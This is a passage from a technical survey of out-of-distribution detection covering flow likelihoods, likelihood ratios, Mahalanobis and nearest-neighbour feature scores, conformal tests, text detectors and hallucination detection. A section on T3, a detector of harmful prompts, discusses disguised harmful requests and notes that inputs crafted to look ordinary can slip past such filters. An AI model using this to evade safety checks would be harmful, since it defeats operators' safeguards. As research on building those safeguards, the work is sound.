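With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation between batches while the gap between the two collections stays the same. But the result applies only to the batch as a whole, and one foreign image among 24 familiar ones barely changes the average.

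Larger batches don't help if foreign inputs have the same average likelihood as normal ones. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the training average than those of new faces. With an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, trained on clothing, the test flagged 1 percent of batches of 25 printed letters, compared with 5 percent of batches of clothing. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare many averages instead of one, using a type of model that also gives probabilities for groups of variables. They compute the threshold from the model alone, without held-out data, so any error in the model can cause false alarms on normal batches.

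By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a two-sided rule is best for single inputs only if f1/f0 is higher at both extremes of density than in between. The ratio has this shape when f1 is an equal mixture of the first two kinds of anomaly in the table. Typicality therefore replaces the assumption that f1 is uniform with a different one, which protects against blank images but slightly reduces power against noisy ones.

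### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues instead try to cancel the part of the likelihood that is unrelated to what makes an input familiar. They assume that each input combines a background, such as the overall mix of letters in a DNA sequence, with patterns specific to the training data. They also assume that the two are independent, so the log-density is the sum of a background term and a pattern term.

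The likelihood-ratio method trains a second model of the same design on copies of the training data in which each position has a fixed probability, usually between 10 and 20 percent, of being replaced with a random value. The replacements destroy most of the specific patterns but leave the background largely intact. The score is the log-density under the first model minus that under the second, and a low score flags the input as out-of-distribution.

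Suppose a model gives a familiar sequence a log-density of −900 for its background and −100 for its patterns, and gives a foreign sequence with a simpler background −600 and −150. The totals are −1,000 and −750, so a low-density rule flags the familiar sequence first. If the background model gives the same values for the backgrounds but −160 and −155 for the patterns, its totals are −1,060 and −755. Subtracting these from the first model's totals leaves a score of 60 for the familiar sequence and 5 for the foreign one, so a rule that flags low scores flags the foreign sequence first.

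The background model is f1 in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The rule is optimal against anomalies that look like randomly altered training data, and it works on other anomalies to the extent that the same ratio ranks them correctly. The replacement probability affects f1, and Ren and colleagues tuned it on foreign inputs different from those in the final test. For bacteria, they tuned it on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later discoveries. They also show how to tune it on simulated foreign inputs.

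Serrà and colleagues' correction for complexity is a ratio of the same kind. Compressing an image to c bits corresponds to giving it probability 2⁻ᶜ, so subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-density gives a log-ratio with the compressor's implied distribution as f1.

A likelihood ratio with a badly chosen f1 can perform worse than plain likelihood. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a likelihood-ratio detector raised the AUC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.026 to 0.851, but lowered it for pictures of clothing against handwritten digits from 0.979 to 0.087.

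### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bomatter and colleagues test the noise from which a flow would generate the image, rather than the image's likelihood. A flow turns Gaussian noise into images, and running it backwards maps each image to 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from the standard bell curve. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the numbers follow the curve, so it would catch the samples without minus signs. A second statistic checks for regular patterns across positions, so it would catch a normal sample with its values sorted into order, which passes the first check. The detector converts each statistic to a rank among normal examples, takes the more extreme of the two, and calibrates the result to control the false-alarm rate.

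The table gives their AUCs for single images, with the same flow behind every method in a row.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
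| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality does worse than guessing on faces against CIFAR-10 because the faces' likelihoods cluster around the most common likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs. The complexity correction seems to depend heavily on the model. For house numbers against faces, it scored 0.077 here but 0.800 in Kim and Yoon's tests with a different flow.

The noise test flags some familiar images with plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn large patches of flat background into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs. A perfect flow would not guarantee success either, because Le Lan and Dinh's swapping construction would still apply.

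Kim and Yoon apply their entropy argument by adding more noise to less familiar images. A network already trained on a large image collection measures how similar a new image is to its closest match among the normal examples. The method adds noise in proportion to the dissimilarity and then computes the likelihood. The AUC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.026 to 0.992. But feeding the flow only the noise gave 0.994, and using the similarity score without any flow gave 0.995. The similarity score therefore accounts for the improvement on this pair, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method outperforms it.

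For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, they also replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUC of about 0.76. Combining these numbers with the flow gave an AUC of 0.816. Plain likelihood had scored 0.997 on that pair, so adding the noise made detection worse overall.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* tested whether a model needs full training to detect out-of-distribution inputs, using the sizes of the gradients in each layer as the score. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting images of single house numbers fell from 0.865 after 100 rounds of training to 0.819 after all 250, while the AUC for small ImageNet photographs rose from 0.589 to 0.700. The best stopping point varied from 1 to 150 rounds across datasets, so a user without examples of anomalies would not know when to stop.

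*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) still scores inputs by density, but computes it on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. The density comes from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, low density detected house numbers with an AUC of 0.933, slightly above the 0.927 of nearest-neighbour distance on the same features. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data and similar-looking foreign images, it scored 0.522, close to guessing. A single fitted Gaussian scored 0.709 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.816, so the features held usable information that the diffusion model did not capture. Classifier features also have limits, which Li and colleagues criticise.

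Järve and colleagues justify the method with the usual argument, which assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed, and suggest that some transformation of the space can always make them so. This is true if the anomalies have a density, because the rearrangement that Le Lan and Dinh used to flatten the normal distribution can flatten the anomaly density f1 instead. But constructing the transformation requires knowing f1.

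## Flagging unfamiliar inputs to deployed models

Many detectors for deployed classifiers score an image's features instead of its pixels. Features are the numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, from which the classifier's last layer computes the logits. Two photographs of the same kind of object tend to have similar features even if few of their pixels match, so the score depends less on how simple an image is. But a detector that scores features can use only the information that the network has learned to encode in them.

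### One photograph, from pixels to decision

Suppose a clinic's network labels retinal photographs as healthy or diseased using only two features. In the training data, healthy photographs cluster around the point (0, 0) and diseased ones around (6, 0). In both clusters, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A new photograph has features (0, 1.5).

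The detector first computes a score. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre,

s(z) = min over classes c of (z − mc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − mc),

where z is the list of features, mc is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With uncorrelated features, this means dividing each difference by the standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The new photograph scores (0/2)² + (1.5/0.5)² = 9. A photograph at (3, 0), halfway between the two centres, scores only 2.25, although it is twice as far from its nearest centre in ordinary distance.

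The detector then converts the score to a conformal p-value, using normal photographs kept out of training. If 7 of 999 calibration photographs score 9 or more, the new photograph has a p-value of 8/1000, or 0.008. If 283 score 2.25 or more, the halfway photograph has a p-value of 0.284.

Finally, the clinic needs a rule for acting on the p-value. It might let the network label photographs with p-values above 0.05, pass those between 0.01 and 0.05 to a person, and refuse the rest. Of 2,000 normal photographs a day, the system would pass about 80 to a person and refuse about 20. This rule refuses the first photograph and accepts the halfway one. The network may still be very unsure whether the halfway one is healthy or diseased, so the clinic needs a separate check for uncertain labels.

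### The region each score accepts

Thresholding the Mahalanobis score gives an acceptance region that is a union of ellipsoids in feature space, one around each class centre, all of the same shape and size. If the classes are Gaussian with the covariance used in the score, equally common and well separated, this union is close to the minimum volume set.

The score ignores how common each class is, which matters when one is rare. For the machine that spends 97 percent of its time in one mode and 3 percent in the other, the minimum volume set leaves out the rare mode. The Mahalanobis region at α = 0.05 includes an interval around each mode, so each has a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. However, its total length is about 7.8, compared with about 4.6 for the minimum volume set, which reduces power against uniform anomalies.

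A deep nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to those of the K-th nearest training example, which is the K-LPE ranking applied to features. The nominal region contains the points that lie in at least K of the equal balls centred on the training examples, so with K = 1 it is the union of the balls. This region can follow a curved cluster that no ellipsoid fits, but only if there are enough examples to fill the cluster.

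Either region may be small in feature space without being small in pixel space. A network also discards information, unlike the invertible re-encodings discussed earlier. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same features, no rule based on those features can distinguish them. For such rules, the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only to the distributions of the features, and the best possible power may be lower than for the original images.

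### Reading the benchmark figures

Image benchmarks usually report the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, or FPR@95. They treat familiar images as the positive class, so a true positive is a familiar image that the detector accepts. Fixing the true positive rate at 95 percent sets α to 0.05. A false positive is a foreign image that the detector accepts, so FPR@95 is the miss rate. A detector that flagged images at random would have an FPR@95 of 95 percent.

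The table gives miss rates from Li and colleagues for two classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each detector scores an input by its classifier's top probability. ResNet-50 is an older standard network. The DINOv2 network is much larger and learned its features from an internet-scale image collection.

| Foreign images | Miss rate, ResNet-50 | Miss rate, largest DINOv2 |
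|---|---|---|
| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Species photographs (iNaturalist) | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Classes related to ImageNet's (ImageNet-OOD) | 77.4% | 56.2% |

Textures are an example of far novelty, since they look unlike the known classes. ImageNet-OOD tests near novelty, which is harder for both networks.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a newer, even harder benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. They examined 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class, and confirmed that 655 show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. More than half of the 655 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed.

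Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. Even the best detector for each classifier missed 64.4 to 80.2 percent of the foreign images. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight classifiers. Models that match images to written class names missed at least 87.0 percent with ordinary scores. Adding names from outside the known classes helped, but every combination still missed at least 51 percent.

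These images passed a human check when ImageNet was built, so they resemble the known classes more closely than most unfamiliar images would. For one strong classifier, the miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked benchmark, which implies a miss rate of roughly 17 to 21 percent on NINCO. At a miss rate of 64.4 percent, the detector still flags 35.6 percent of the foreign images, about seven times as many as random flagging would at the same α.

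### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because a feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A detector that relies on a classifier's features can miss unfamiliar inputs when training removes the information that distinguishes them. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

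To measure how much information is missing from the features of larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Even with access to foreign images in training, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on hard datasets. With the largest DINOv2 network, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some of the images that a linear one cannot.

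The second problem is that the useful features are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues selected the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given out-of-distribution dataset from normal data, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from those directions alone. This raised AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and species photographs, so someone with only normal data cannot tell which directions to keep.

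A better density model does not solve this problem either. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a Gaussian for each class, with a covariance estimated from the data. Li and colleagues replaced this covariance step by step with one that treats all directions alike. At every step, the model fitted familiar images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD images better.

They explain the effect with an example in which normal readings follow the standard bell curve and anomalies follow the same curve centred on 2. The correct density flags both tails and has an AUC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the normal readings badly, but it gives higher readings a lower density. It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio and reaches the maximum possible AUC of 0.921. If the anomalies were centred on −2, this model would do far worse than guessing.

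By the Neyman–Pearson argument, even an exact density is the best score only if the likelihood ratio falls as the density rises. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that probability depends on the anomaly density f1, so it cannot be estimated from normal examples alone.

Text classifiers show similar failures. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96 percent accurate on familiar data, but at α = 0.05, scores based on its logits missed 95 to 96 percent of sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than random flagging. They missed 83 to 88 percent of pairs from a question-answering dataset.

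### How far better detectors answer the criticism

Defenders of feature-based detection can reply that features often contain enough information for a useful detector, even if nothing guarantees it. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, so that only its direction matters. Across a wide range of ImageNet classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance computed from these normalised features consistently beat nearest-neighbour scores.

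The same normalisation improved the relative Mahalanobis distance in 39 of 44 cases. This variant subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, so it acts as a likelihood ratio with that Gaussian in place of f1. Combining normalisation with the relative distance gave the best classifier-based result on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Some reported failures also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector with an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The benchmark counted memos as foreign, but the documents used to train the network and fit the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained, the detector's AUC on memos rose to 0.911. The AUC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and that of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.634 to 0.924.

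Errors of this kind do not explain most of the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran's test for them flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets, and Balachandran attributes that alarm to the difficulty of the pair rather than to a leak. Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier given labelled foreign examples reached AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 using the same signals as the audited detector, and no detector without such examples matched it. This supports the claim that the signals may contain the information needed to recognise foreign inputs even though normal data do not show where to find it.

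Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but it also means that an input can fall outside a model's list of labels and still resemble its training data. The images in ImageNet-OOD, for example, come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which some of the best classifiers were pretrained. Detection improved sharply for these classifiers, probably because they had already learned from similar images. A user therefore has to decide whether the detector should flag inputs that don't fit the labels or inputs that are unlike the training data.

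The criticism therefore rules out a general guarantee of power. Feature-based detectors still work well when the features happen to separate foreign inputs from familiar ones, but a user can check this only for kinds of input that are available for testing.

### A conformal test for each class

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) changes the features themselves by training the network on artificial outliers. The method starts at the centre of each class and moves along directions in which the features vary little, until the Mahalanobis score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of calibration scores. It places outliers there and trains the network to separate them from real examples. This amounts to choosing an f1 that concentrates anomalies just outside the known classes.

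One way to detect out-of-distribution images is the energy score, which is −log of the sum of e raised to each logit. Unlike the softmax probabilities, it changes when the same number is added to every logit. For example, the logits 10 and 7 give an energy of −10.05, while −10 and −13 give 9.95, although both pairs give the same probabilities.

Karzanov and Detyniecki compute a conformal p-value for each class, using only calibration examples of that class. They flag the input if the largest of these p-values is below α. For a normal input, the largest p-value is at least as high as the one for its true class, so the false-alarm rate is at most α within every class, including rare ones.

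The table compares the two approaches on four datasets. The foreign images were digits in unfamiliar colours, similar dog breeds, damaged versions of familiar objects, and retinal photographs with other eye diseases. The last column gives the best result from three versions of the training method.

| Dataset | Training images | Miss rate at α = 5%, energy | AUC, energy | AUC, conformal, same training | AUC, best conformal |
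|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 60,000 | 1.0% | 0.995 | 0.760 | 0.989 |
| Dog breeds | 1,394 | 0.0% | 0.996 | 0.024 | 0.500 |
| Industrial objects | 1,319 | 23.1% | 0.956 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Retinal photographs | 28,086 | 73.0% | 0.792 | 0.311 | 0.676 |

Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that small calibration sets caused the collapse on dogs and industrial objects. The coloured digits had about 600 calibration examples per class, a tenth of the training images. The same proportion would leave about 14 calibration examples for each of the ten dog breeds. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 1/15, or 0.067, so the test could not flag anything at α = 0.05.

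Small calibration sets cannot fully explain this result. They create ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5, but an AUC of 0.024 means that the test ranked almost every foreign dog as more normal than the familiar ones. The conformal test also performed worse than the energy score on the retinal photographs, where data were more plentiful. Its guarantee on false alarms still holds despite these results.

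### Unfamiliar documents

Language models represent each token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a list of features. The simplest detector averages these lists and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Hofmann and colleagues show that averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every normal text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while a foreign text has tokens with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no score based on the average can distinguish the texts.

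AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns a set of directions from normal text and, for each direction, gives more weight to tokens that point that way. For the direction (1, 1), the two normal tokens have projections of 2 and −2. Weights proportional to e raised to these projections give an average of 1.93. Both foreign tokens have a projection of 0, so their average is 0 and the texts are easy to separate. The score adds up, over all directions, the squared difference between a text's weighted average and the normal value. With equal weights and as many directions as features, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

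Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The table gives miss rates with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal articles. Deep SVDD, the best earlier method in this test, trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point.

| Foreign documents | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 99.4% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
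| Articles from 38 publications | 64.0% | 88.5% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 51.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 60.6% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

The largest gains were on news from other publishers, the unfamiliar texts in the test that were most similar to the training data. The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. Using scores computed from that model's output, the best earlier method missed 77.1 percent of unfamiliar texts on average, and AP-OOD missed 70.4 percent.

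Hofmann and colleagues point out that the nominal distribution becomes ambiguous when this approach is extended to general-purpose language models. Developers often keep the training data secret, the data cover an enormous range of subjects, and training has several phases with different data. Even with a perfect estimator, a user would first have to decide which texts count as normal.

### Unacceptable prompts

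*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defines normal inputs as acceptable prompts. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe examples, with no harmful text, and flags inputs that differ from them. Companies more often use classifiers trained to recognise known kinds of harm, but these classifiers may fail on new kinds.

T3 uses three language models, each of which converts a prompt into a list of features. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every safe example, large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test, and records whether this ball contains any safe examples and what share of them it contains. This gives four numbers per model, or 12 in total.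 A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the same 12 numbers for safe examples, then scores the prompt.

The union of balls around the safe examples is a rough nominal region. The balls are largest where safe examples are sparse, which is where a minimum volume set would leave points out. Counting how many balls contain a prompt partly corrects for this. The ball around a new prompt depends on the rest of the batch, so the same prompt can score differently in different batches.

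Ganguly and colleagues also report FPR@95, but they treat harmful prompts as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is therefore the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of harmful ones, which is the false-alarm rate α at a power of 95 percent. The table gives this rate for the SVM version and for the best of the other methods they tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | T3 | Best other method |
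|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Hateful tweets (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Toxic online comments (Civil Comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Harmful questions and answers (BeaverTails) | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| Borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 25.2% | 14.8% |

Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction from the best baseline on offensive tweets. But their table also includes Perspective API, a commercial moderation service with a rate of 51.7 percent, and the reduction from that rate is about 26-fold. T3 also does not perform best in every comparison, as the last two rows and the online comments show.

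The largest gains may partly reflect genre, since the safe examples were instructions and answers written for chatbots, while the harmful ones in the first two rows were tweets. A detector that flagged every tweet, harmless or not, would do very well on these benchmarks. The same doubt applies to T3's consistent AUC of about 0.98 across 14 languages, because its safe examples were in English and an unfamiliar language alone could trigger an alarm.

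A test that drew both groups from one source removed this advantage. The safe group contained chatbot answers that people had preferred, and the harmful group the answers they had rejected. Neither T3 nor any other method did significantly better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues note that the preferred answers also contained a lot of profanity and often differed from the rejected ones by only a few words. If the normal examples include harmful text, a detector that flags departures from them will accept similar text.

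T3 did better on harmful requests disguised as questions from a student, with an AUC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 4.4 percent. The disguise was meant to fool chatbots rather than this detector. A calibrated false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the detector will catch inputs that someone has chosen to look ordinary to it.

Deploying T3 also requires a different way of setting the threshold. Setting it to catch 95 percent of harmful prompts requires a sample of harmful prompts, and the same threshold may catch a far smaller share of harmful prompts of a new kind. An operator with only safe prompts can instead set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, but won't know what share of harmful prompts it will catch.

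### Novelty, error and harm

A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. For example, a good digit classifier trained only on handwritten digits may also read typed ones. Li and colleagues argue that users often want models to cope with such changes instead of flagging them, but training for detection can make models worse at this. When they trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of known classes fell by more than 10 percent.

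Unfamiliar inputs sometimes lead to errors. Hofmann and colleagues report that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". But models also fail on familiar inputs, as when the skin classifier confidently labelled a case of shingles as hives.

Suppose a model gets 5 percent of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 40 percent of 100 novel inputs wrong. A perfect novelty detector flags all 100 novel inputs. It catches 40 of the 85 errors, misses the 45 on familiar inputs, and stops 60 answers that would have been correct.

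Detecting errors directly is a separate task, even when it uses similar scores. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an incorrect answer and adapts two out-of-distribution scores to detect it. One measures how close the model's features are to the point where it would choose a different next token, averaged over the answer. On commonsense questions put to a small language model, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.632 for a standard measure based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

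All the questions came from one dataset, so the score was detecting uncertainty between possible answers rather than unfamiliar questions. Liu and colleagues also had to replace the average of the training features with a formula based on the model's last layer, because the full training data were too large to process. If a model gives a confident but wrong answer to a familiar question, both this score and a novelty detector may miss the error.

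Harm is a third property, because how unusual a request is does not determine whether it is harmful. A system that must limit unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and harmful requests therefore needs a measure of power for each, using test examples of that kind.
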